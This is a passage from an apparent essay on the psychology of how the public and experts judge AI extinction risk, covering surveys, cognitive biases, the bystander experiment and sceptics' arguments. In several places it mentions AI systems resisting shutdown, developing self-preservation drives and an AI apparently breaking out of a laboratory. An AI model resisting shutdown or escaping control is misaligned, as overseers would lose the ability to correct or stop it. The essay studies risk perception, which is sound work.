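| Zebras dying | 44% | 35% |
| People becoming unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| People dying, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People dying, with a wonderful future for humanity if it survives | 77% | 67% |

In the American sample, all the differences from the first version were statistically significant except the one for infertility. Among Oxford students, the share who thought the second step was worse rose from 37 per cent in the first version to 77 per cent in the last. Among people whose main cause was preventing extinction, 86 per cent thought so in the first version, without any prompting.

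The majority's answer is defensible. Eighty per cent of eight billion people is 6.4 billion, which leaves 1.6 billion to die in the second step. If the badness of a catastrophe lies in the people it kills, the first step is four times as bad. People who judge it this way do not share Parfit's view about people who would otherwise have been born. But the other versions suggest that many participants had not thought about the future at all. The zebra version has the same arithmetic but got a different answer, presumably because people think less about each zebra and more about the species. The reminder only pointed out an obvious consequence, yet it doubled the share who agreed with Parfit in both countries, though some participants may have given the answer they thought was wanted. The version with the wonderful future gives people more to lose, so a changed answer there doesn't mean that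 the first one was careless.

This explains why the public does not treat extinction as a special kind of disaster, but it does not explain well why people dismiss the risk. Someone who thinks that losing 80 per cent of humanity is nearly as bad as losing everyone still has good reason to prevent both. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that 78 per cent thought extinction would be bad, and respondents rated the need to prevent it at 6 out of 7 on average.

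### How likely is likely enough?

People also don't seem to think extinction is wildly unlikely. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans and Chinese how likely it was to happen this century. The median answer was 5 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China, while a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk gave a median of 6 per cent. But when asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, Americans gave a median of 30 per cent and Chinese 40 per cent.

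Another group of Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Yet when asked about extinction alone, 63 per cent had agreed that reducing the risk of it should be the very highest priority. Opinion polls on AI show the same gap between how people rate an issue by itself and how they rank it against others.

Coleman and colleagues then tested whether a comparison would help people grasp the scale of extinction. They asked half of a sample of 1,000 Americans to consider a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million before considering a risk to the whole world. This lowered the median probability they required from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, but they gave extinction no higher priority over healthcare or schools than the other half did. In another experiment, people took 10 to 15 minutes of training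 in expected value, which means multiplying the size of a loss by its probability. Their priorities stayed the same, and their median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among people without the training.

A threshold of 30 per cent is hard to justify by arithmetic, even for someone who cares only about people now alive. The campaign group PauseAI points out in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that a 1 per cent chance of eight billion deaths is equivalent to the certain death of 80 million people. But a sensible government would also ask how much of the risk its money could remove. Someone who thinks it could remove almost none can put healthcare first without misjudging the scale of the risk. Most of the participants thought that society could reduce the risk, but the researchers did not ask by how much. The researchers suspect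 that people's priorities are fairly fixed and have little to do with the numbers they give.

All these questions were about extinction from any cause, with AI as one example alongside nuclear war and asteroids. If the results carry over to AI specifically, insensitivity to scale lowers the priority people give to AI risk more than it lowers their estimate of that risk.

### Optimism about one's own future

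Optimism bias is people's tendency to think that bad things are less likely to happen to them than to others, or that their plans will go better than they do. Buehler and colleagues tested the second kind in 1994 on psychology students who were finishing a thesis. They asked each student to predict when they would finish, both realistically and if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The students took 55 days on average, 22 days longer than their realistic forecast and a week longer than their worst case. In a later study, students named a date by which they were 99 per cent sure they would finish an academic project, and only 45 per cent met it.

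Critch's list includes optimism bias, supported by summaries of many studies of health and accidents. But some of the apparent bias may be correct judgement. If 5% of drivers cause most of the crashes, the other 95% are right to say they are safer than average.

Critch thought that the bias applied directly to an AI catastrophe, because the people who released the system would die too. But it doesn't quite explain how the general public sees such a catastrophe. The bias leads people to think they are safer than their neighbours, and nobody can be safer than his neighbours from an event that kills everyone. It better fits smaller harms, such as losing a job, where polls do show people worrying more about society than about themselves. It also fits developers, who can believe that their own system is safer than a competitor's.

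Most of Critch's list is about developers. He includes the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their influence over events, and cites a summary of 53 experiments on it. People also come to like what they see often, so engineers who work with a system every day may trust it more than they should. Software teams tend to persist with a failing design because they have already put so much into it. These are plausible worries about the people whose judgement matters most, but the evidence comes from gamblers, drivers and office projects. Nobody seems to have measured whether engineers at an AI company trust their own model more than outsiders do, though the study would be fairly easy to run.

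People usually underestimate how long their plans will take, as students do when they predict when they will finish their theses. This is a reason to doubt some of the alarm about AI, since a company that expects to build advanced AI in two years will probably need longer. But the company may be just as wrong about how soon it can make the system safe.

### Distance in time

People often say that AI risk feels too remote to care about. The psychological theory behind this is construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or space, unlikely, or happening to someone else. In the founding experiment, Liberman and Trope (1998) asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 things, such as locking a door, either tomorrow or next year, and to choose a concrete description of each ("putting a key in the lock") or an abstract one ("securing the house").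 People who imagined next year chose the abstract description more often. A random member of that group would choose it more often than a random member of the "tomorrow" group about 74 per cent of the time.

Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated the experiment in 78 laboratories. In the test of time, which about 2,900 people took, the 74 per cent fell to about 52, where 50 would mean no effect. Among other participants, distance in space and in likelihood had no measurable effect. Social distance seemed to have the opposite of the predicted effect, but this disappeared when the researchers corrected for some answers being more pleasant than others.

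Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, blaming inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions. They also reported a reanalysis and a new study that both show an effect of time. Inattention can hide a real effect, but an experiment on 32 people can only detect a large one, so when such a small study finds an effect, the estimate is often too large. The effect of time is probably real but much smaller than psychologists believed.

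This failure should also lower confidence in Critch's list, at least a little. Construal-level theory also had a summary of more than a hundred experiments, which reported a medium-sized effect. If journals publish mostly successful experiments, a summary of published results will look impressive even when there is little real effect.

Even a solid effect would leave a gap in the argument, because people can think about something abstractly and still care about it. The public also doesn't expect advanced AI to be far away. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2023 the median American guess was two years until artificial general intelligence, a common name for advanced AI, and five until superintelligence, excluding those who said it would never come. Many respondents can't have had a clear idea of what they were predicting, but they weren't thinking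 of a distant future. Experts more often use distance in time as an argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts whether they agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Someone who agrees may have worked out how much time there is, and that claim has to be judged on the evidence.

### Things that double

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor each period, as a debt does at compound interest. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to treat such growth as if it followed a straight line. In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the first years of a series that multiplied by about 2.7 every year and asked them to estimate its value in the tenth year. The correct answer was about 22,000, but 90 per cent of the participants guessed less than half of that.

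*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that people extend exponential growth by multiplying, not by drawing a straight line, but they use much too small a factor. In the earlier experiments, someone who watched a quantity double at every step would typically have extended it as though it grew by about 15 per cent each time. Showing people more of the series didn't improve their estimates.

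Suppose an AI system can handle tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. After four months, the system can handle two-hour tasks. Someone who expects it to gain another hour every four months will predict ten-hour tasks after three years. But the length will have doubled nine times by then, reaching 512 hours, or about thirteen working weeks. Someone who expects 15 percent growth every four months will predict only about three and a half hours. A manager who plans for ten-hour tasks would check the system's work at the end of the day, which is no use if the system can work alone for months.

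Exponential growth bias has replicated better than most biases. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans during the first weeks of the pandemic to estimate the number of cases on each of the past five days. Participants' estimates were too high for the early days and too low for the last ones, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent on average. When the researchers led people through the arithmetic in small steps, the error shrank and support for distancing rose. The bias can therefore change what people want done, which Coleman and colleagues could not show for insensitivity to scale. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that even people with advanced training in mathematics make the error.

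People's tendency to underestimate exponential growth also depends on how the growth is described. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, people forecast an epidemic that would reach almost a million cases. When told that cases were growing by 26 per cent a day, 90 per cent of them showed this bias, and the median guess was 15,000. When told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth, 67 per cent showed it, and the median was 256,000. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that people's estimates were much more accurate when they saw a chart with a logarithmic scale, on which steady doubling appears as a straight line. Researchers usually report AI progress as a doubling time and often plot it on such a chart, so their readers probably make a smaller error than Wagenaar's subjects did.

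Few people have tested the bias on AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* comes close. It describes a survey in which experts, members of the public and people with a record of accurate forecasts predicted how long a task AI systems would soon be able to complete. But a forecast can be too low for many reasons besides bad arithmetic. Well-informed people have had mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was mostly accurate on tests of AI research skills, though the forecasters were largely junior AI professionals who already expected rapid progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a researcher at METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, admits that the forecasts they made in January 2026 for the end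 of the year looked much too low within weeks. If someone who studies the trend for a living can underestimate it, ordinary readers probably do too.

Some commentators treat any low forecast as a sign of bias. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* calls the repeated underestimates of AI progress "exponential blindness". It was criticizing *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concluded that the fastest growth was already over. On the day that paper came out, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that kept to the old trend. Those releases are evidence against the view that growth has already slowed, but they can't show that it will never slow. Ge and colleagues could also clearly recognize an exponential curve, but they disputed that METR's data followed one.

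Projecting from a doubling time is also risky. If the doubling time in the invented example were really eight months, the system would handle tasks of about 23 hours after three years, and an estimate that assumed four months would be more than twenty times too high. People who guess by eye will probably underestimate what AI will be able to do, while those who calculate can be wrong in either direction.

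### When the same habits exaggerate

Ron Theusch got his example of an AI catastrophe from *The Terminator*, since history has none. The availability heuristic therefore doesn't have to make people complacent, because they can recall a vivid film instead of a real event. The Americans who told YouGov that aliens might wipe us out can't have been remembering a real invasion. Yudkowsky thinks we underestimate extinction because we have no memory of it, but he also warns against treating films as historical cases. PauseAI thinks fiction makes people too calm because the hero usually wins. That may be true of how worried people feel, but a film with a happy ending still gives them a disaster to recall. For AI, availability probably makes people overestimate the dramatic dangers relative to the dull ones that films are unlikely to show.

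Dread can also inflate an estimate of risk. In experiments by Finucane and colleagues in 2000, people who read that a technology such as nuclear power was riskier than they had thought also rated its benefits lower, though they had learned nothing new about its benefits. People who read that it was more useful rated it safer. They seemed to base both ratings on a single feeling about the technology, especially under time pressure. Yudkowsky recalls that AI, the technology from which he expected the most good, at first gave him "not the least anxiety". But Americans now tend to expect harm from AI, and if the finding holds for AI, that feeling also raises their estimates of the risk of extinction, regardless of the evidence.

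A detailed story can also seem more likely than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely. Johnson and colleagues (1993) asked business students who were about to travel to Bangkok what they would pay for terrorism insurance. Those asked about covering only the flight home offered $17.19 on average, while those asked about covering the entire trip offered $7.44. Similarly, a step-by-step account of how an AI seizes a laboratory and releases a virus may frighten people more than the claim that something could go badly wrong, though the general claim is more probable because it covers the virus scenario and many others.

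Reassurance can mislead in the same way. Suppose we are safe only if seven independent precautions all work, and each has a 90 per cent chance of working. The chance that all seven work is about 48 per cent, but people tend to guess higher because each one sounds reliable. They also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. They are therefore likely to overestimate the probability of a frightening story with seven steps and underestimate the probability of a danger that could arrive in seven ways.

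## Taking cues from experts, peers and films

Few people can check for themselves whether a very capable AI system would pursue the wrong goal and resist its operators. People who hear the argument that it would will probably judge it by how others react, especially those who seem knowledgeable, as most of us do with bridges and vaccines. This usually works well, but it fails when those others are calm only because they are also relying on someone else's reaction.

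### The smoke-filled room

Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, produced this failure in an experiment. Students answered a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of those who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. In five of the eight groups of three students, nobody reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Of the students who sat with two actors pretending not to care, only 10 per cent reported it.

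Three people should be more likely to report smoke than one. If each had behaved like the students who sat alone, 25 per cent of whom stayed silent, the chance of all three staying silent would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or less than 2 per cent. About 98 per cent of the groups should therefore have reported the smoke, but only 38 per cent did. Eight groups is a very small sample, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

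Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Each student kept a calm face while working out whether to worry, and took the calm of the other two as a sign that nothing was wrong. People in a group also tend to assume that someone else will act, as FORRT's *Bystander Effect* explains.

The students may have been frightened and hidden it to avoid looking foolish, or the calm around them may have persuaded them that the smoke was harmless. Latané and Darley leaned towards the second explanation, and the students who stayed tended to say they hadn't thought it was smoke. With AI, a private survey should find more worry than people express in public if they are hiding their fear, but not if other people's calm has persuaded them.

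The comparison is also a little unfair to people who are calm about AI. None of the students had inspected the vent, whereas some AI researchers have read the arguments about catastrophe and rejected them. Their calm is some evidence against the danger, as a firefighter's calm about the smoke would be.

### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, applied the experiment to AI. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. Yet people who would sit still in smoke will leave when an alarm rings, because the alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone has heard it and knows that everyone else has too, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He concluded that people who hesitate are mostly afraid of embarrassment, and that they mistake this fear for doubt about the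 fire.

Yudkowsky wrote that some people wanted to put off safety work until there was a clear sign that general AI was near. He predicted that no sign would convince everyone before such a system was running. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised one. Yudkowsky didn't claim that such forecasts always mean a breakthrough is near. People also said "fifty years" when flight really was decades off, and he thought the problem looks equally hard to those working on it in both cases.

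Impressive feats don't settle whether general AI is close, because anyone can reply that the task was easier than it looked. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned at least as much about chess as about progress in AI. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, people also once thought that success at Go, art or driving would show that general AI was imminent, but machines have managed all three and people still don't agree that it is. The page distinguishes a fire alarm, which is an agreed sign that general AI is close, from a "warning shot", such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. The break-in at Hugging Face was a warning shot in this sense.

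Yudkowsky offers a way to tell whether doubt or embarrassment is stopping someone from acting. A person might think there is a 50 per cent chance of general AI within a certain number of years, and feel that this is too uncertain to act on. They can then imagine that everyone else gave the same estimate and thought it right to act. If acting then feels easy, uncertainty was not what held them back. The test isn't perfect, since other people's agreement would also be evidence that the estimate was right.

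Grace (2021) replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that even fires rarely have fire alarms in this sense. Katja Grace is the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. She describes a rerun of the smoke experiment in which a real alarm rang and people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. In 1979 ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks people usually come to act on a danger as evidence accumulates, discussion grows and a few people risk looking silly by speaking up early. Embarrassment slows this down but doesn't stop it, so she wants each of us to allow for the bias towards calm and make it easier for others to speak.

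Grace is probably right about how concern spreads, but such a slow process is enough only if the danger also develops slowly. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people respond to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. An alarm for AI would need similar preparation, with people agreeing beforehand what to do in response to particular results.

### The warnings of September 2026

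The nearest thing to a fire alarm so far came in September 2026. Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September in a series of posts, one of which drew about 24 million views, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers put it more mildly to the press than in private. Other researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then gave their own warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Amodei's essay and Altman's agreement followed within days.

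This is much as Grace described, with one person risking embarrassment and making it easier for others to follow. But it fits badly with part of Yudkowsky's forecast, which was that the heads of major research groups would keep mocking the fear of extinction almost until the end, and that any general panic would start with a Hollywood film. In 2026, two of the best-known company heads were asking for caution, after a real break-in and a resignation. Yudkowsky could answer that the end isn't close yet.

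But people who hear a fire alarm also know what to do, and the September warnings left that open. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought Amodei was asking for too little, because a company could stop without waiting for the others. As Yudkowsky predicted, people could still argue about the evidence, and researchers didn't even agree on whether general AI had already arrived. In early October the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had worked on AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 per cent thought general AI already existed, while 52 per cent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

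SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) complains that people read the warnings and then asked a chatbot to summarise a document, perhaps within the hour. This is weaker evidence of dismissal than it seems, because one person giving up chatbots would make no noticeable difference to the risk. Someone can take the risk seriously and still use a chatbot, just as someone can believe in climate change and still drive to work.

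### What experts say when asked

People have disagreed for years about what AI experts believe. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed AI researchers and concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Etzioni, notes that he relied on a survey after criticising Bostrom for relying on surveys, and that he never addressed Bostrom's argument.

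Individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from below 1 per cent (LeCun) to 99 per cent (Yampolskiy). Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that David Krueger, an AI safety researcher formerly at Cambridge, thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Irving puts the chance at about 50 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at at least 10 per cent, which he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

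Irving and Nanda gave their estimates in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. As SMARTmania reports, Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and admits that the sample isn't representative. Members of safety teams are over-represented, and those who agreed to take part were mostly people with something to say. The interviews show that some informed people are very worried, but not how common such views are.

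AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. Since 2016 it has questioned those who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. The median researcher saw a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent in 2023.

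This increase is smaller than it sounds. The average rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. In 2024, AI Impacts combined three versions of the question and found that 51 per cent of researchers had answered at least 10 per cent. If a few dozen of those researchers had answered 5 per cent instead, the median would have fallen below 10 per cent.

Researchers' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have changed more. In 2016 they gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, and in the latest survey the date was 2042. But when AI Impacts asked the similar question of when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Yudkowsky had noticed a similar gap in the 2016 survey and thought it showed that people were giving estimates they were in no position to make. A reader of his essay suggested that the survey had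 first asked about several particular jobs, so people felt they had to give a later date for all occupations together. Either explanation is a reason not to rely on the exact years.

Only about one researcher in ten responded to AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and the rest may think differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers thought the survey was biased towards alarm, and also raises the question of who funds AI Impacts. However, AI Impacts believes its sample includes too few people from the leading AI companies, where many of the 2026 warnings came from.

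These results help answer the question left open by the smoke-filled room experiment. A typical researcher who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent isn't calm, yet for years the profession sounded calm in public, so at least some researchers were probably hiding their worry.

Many of these experts are nonetheless hopeful about AI. In the Cybernews survey, 49 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run and 29 per cent expected it to be bad. Yet 64 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. In a survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping that development.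 Trusting the experts is therefore no reason to dismiss the risk.

### Do sceptical experts know the arguments?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field, a researcher on a fellowship in Cambridge, emailed 1,090 people, and 111 took part. He mostly contacted researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Of those who took part, about two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers.

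Field asked 111 experts how well they knew certain terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's point that different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, while 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21 per cent had heard of it. "Scalable oversight", the supervision of AI systems that are more capable than people, was unfamiliar to 58 per cent, and even "the alignment problem" was unfamiliar to a third.

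People who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others. People who knew about instrumental convergence were also less inclined to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which means that familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion.

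Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. His data can't show this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the concern may come first. The roughly ten safety researchers knew the terms well and were the most worried, so they would strengthen the correlation by themselves. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

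The correlation could also come from who chose to answer the survey. Suppose sceptics who have read the safety literature find it silly and delete Field's email, while sceptics who have never read it answer out of curiosity. The survey would then contain few well-read sceptics, and reading the literature would appear to go with worry even if it had no effect on anyone's views.

An expert can also know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

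The survey included one experiment, in which Field randomly assigned participants to read a short warning by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Views shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift could be due to chance and differed little between texts. Because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, Field's survey doesn't show that learning about AI safety makes experts more worried.

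The experts seem to disagree more about what AI will be. Field found that their beliefs fall into two groups. Some see future AI as a tool that has no goals of its own and that people can switch off, and others see it as an agent that will develop its own drives. Even so, 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought people generally overstate those risks. Many may think that a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

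### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes closer to testing whether people become more worried when they hear the arguments, because it compares the same people before and after the event. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes at Harvard in March 2026. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counter-arguments.

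As with the AI Impacts survey, the rise in the median, from 50 to 70 per cent, exaggerates the change. People chose from ranges such as 40–60 per cent and 60–80 per cent, so the median could only move by a whole range. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of the 89 participants didn't change their answer. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

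There was no control group, so we can't tell whether the arguments or something else about the evening changed people's minds. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the volunteer audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Sitting among people who take the danger seriously could raise someone's estimate of it whatever the speaker said, the reverse of what happened in the smoke-filled room. People may also have guessed which answer the organisers hoped for. Soares and Kestin wrote the paper themselves.

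The study also gives some reason to doubt Field's explanation. Before the talk, people who had heard a lot about AI risk gave roughly the same estimates as people who had heard little. If familiarity made people worried, the two groups should have differed beforehand. But everyone there had chosen to attend a talk about AI causing human extinction, so few sceptics are likely to have come, whether or not they knew the subject. A better study would invite people to an evening lecture and randomly assign half of them to one on another subject.

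### Why researchers kept quiet

Krueger had an experience similar to the smoke-filled room. In his 2023 article *Facing AI extinction*, he recalls that he knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he decided that their reasons were mainly cultural and historical.

AI had gone through several cycles of hype, in which researchers promised too much and failed to deliver. By 2012, Krueger writes, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and were working on narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. When people outside the field raised the question, researchers quickly dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. In Krueger's experience, the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves.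 He adds that the worry is easy to dismiss because no safe experiment can settle whether an AI system would kill everyone.

People embarrassed by past AI hype have some reason to ignore new grand claims, since anyone who ignored every such claim between 1960 and 2010 would have been right nearly every time. But the same rule will also lead them to ignore the first grand claim that is true.

Russell also blamed tribalism. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he described a debate that had split into camps for and against AI. A researcher who pointed out a risk seemed to be attacking the whole field, even though an engineer who worries that a bridge might collapse isn't against bridges. Field notes that people now call each other "doomers" and "accelerationists", which makes it even harder to change one's mind without changing sides.

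Yudkowsky describes a conference panel where most of the famous researchers agreed that general AI was very far off. Two of them kept quiet, and the audience could easily have assumed that they agreed, just as the students in the smoke misread each other. Yudkowsky then asked the panel to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists gave hesitant answers. One was having a robot put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any.

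All of these accounts come from people who think the danger is serious, and none includes figures on how many researchers kept quiet or why. Coxon's remark that executives soften their words for the press suggests that some people still hold back. But by 2026 some researchers may also have begun to feel pressure in the other direction. A researcher who thinks the danger is tiny may prefer not to say so at a company whose chief executive warns of catastrophe.

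### The film everyone has seen

In 2023 a reporter at the White House asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth. Krueger recalls that the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, couldn't suppress her laughter. Viewers with no opinion about AI would have taken her laughter as a sign that the question was silly.

People laugh easily at the risks of advanced AI because they already know the story from films. The killer robots of *The Terminator* are much easier to remember and laugh at than an argument about AI with badly chosen goals. That argument doesn't depend on robots or a conscious machine. Someone who dismisses the film as absurd may think they have answered the argument without having considered it.

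Experts can do this too. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one expert named the idea of AI systems becoming conscious and trying to eliminate humans, as in many films. That is a misconception, but the case made by Bostrom and Russell does not depend on it.

Sridhar, a computer scientist in Montreal, and her co-authors begin a sceptical essay by calling extinction by superintelligent AI "a well-known Hollywood plotline". They go on to give reasons for their view, but the opening leads readers to expect fiction before they reach those reasons. A danger can be real even if it has been the plot of a film, and there were films about pandemics long before 2020.

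An Air Mail article on Russell suggests that Hollywood may have lulled people into treating runaway AI as science fiction. Russell had been warning about AI since the 1990s, but few people listened until ChatGPT appeared. *The Terminator* was just as famous before ChatGPT as after, so the film can't fully explain the change. Being able to talk to an AI probably mattered more.

The evidence that science fiction makes people dismiss AI risk is mostly anecdotes like these. Researchers could test this effect by giving two groups the same written argument, adding a picture from *The Terminator* to one group's copies, and asking both groups how likely the danger seemed and how silly the argument sounded. The picture might well raise both ratings.

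## Arguments that it cannot happen, is far off or can easily be stopped

People who laugh at *The Terminator* may also have good reasons to doubt the danger. Sceptics usually argue that nobody can build advanced AI, that nobody will build it for a long time, or that people could easily stop it if it went wrong. The case for urgent action depends on all three claims being false, so a sceptic needs to establish only one.

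### Many kinds of intelligence

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, argued in his essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" that superintelligence is a confused idea. He sees intelligence as a bundle of separate abilities, such as memory, spatial reasoning and social sense. One mind can have more of one ability and less of another, so nobody can rank all minds on a single scale. On this view, "smarter than humans" has no meaning, and people who fear such a machine don't fear anything specific.

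In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell accepts that intelligence has many dimensions and agrees that it would be meaningless to ask whether the Go-playing program AlphaGo is more intelligent than Google's search engine. But chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Even so, chimpanzees survive only because people let them. One species can control another without being better at everything, as long as it is better at the things that give it control.

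Kelly's argument does leave those who give the warnings with the useful question of what abilities an AI system would need to escape control. A system could prove theorems better than any mathematician and still be hopeless at winning a stranger's trust. Kelly also mocked the belief that thinking alone can solve any problem, which he called "thinkism", and the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't refute this criticism. A brilliant machine would still have to run experiments, and a drug trial takes as long as the patients take to respond. This limits how fast intelligence can change the physical world, but it matters less in software, where many experiments take minutes.

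### Are language models a dead end?

Yann LeCun expects advanced AI to arrive, but not from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. LeCun argues that people and animals learn most of what they know about the world by seeing and acting, and that text contains little of this knowledge. A cat, for example, can judge whether a shelf will hold its weight without having learned from text.

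He also makes a mathematical argument. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of making the answer irreparably wrong, an answer of *n* pieces has a probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ of being right. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces will be right about 37 per cent of the time, and an answer of 10,000 pieces will almost never be right.

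The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the model can never repair a mistake. In November 2026, Mother Jones reported that a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have used its model, Claude, to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If errors only piled up, no model could write 76,000 correct lines, but a model with a checker can find its mistakes and try again.

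LeCun could reply that mathematics is a special case, because nobody can check a business plan or a peace treaty in Lean. That is a good reason not to infer too much from the proof. But even if he is right about language models, his argument is a reason to expect a delay. It doesn't show that advanced AI is impossible, and he is trying to build it himself by another method.

Outright claims of impossibility are rare and thinly argued. Russell quotes one from AI100, a long-running study based at Stanford University, which stated without argument or evidence that superhuman robots are probably not even possible.

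### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who has led AI research at Google and Baidu, compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His argument assumes that advanced AI is far off and that work on a far-off problem can wait. One point in its favour is that anyone planning for crowding on Mars today would have to guess at the design of cities that nobody has built.

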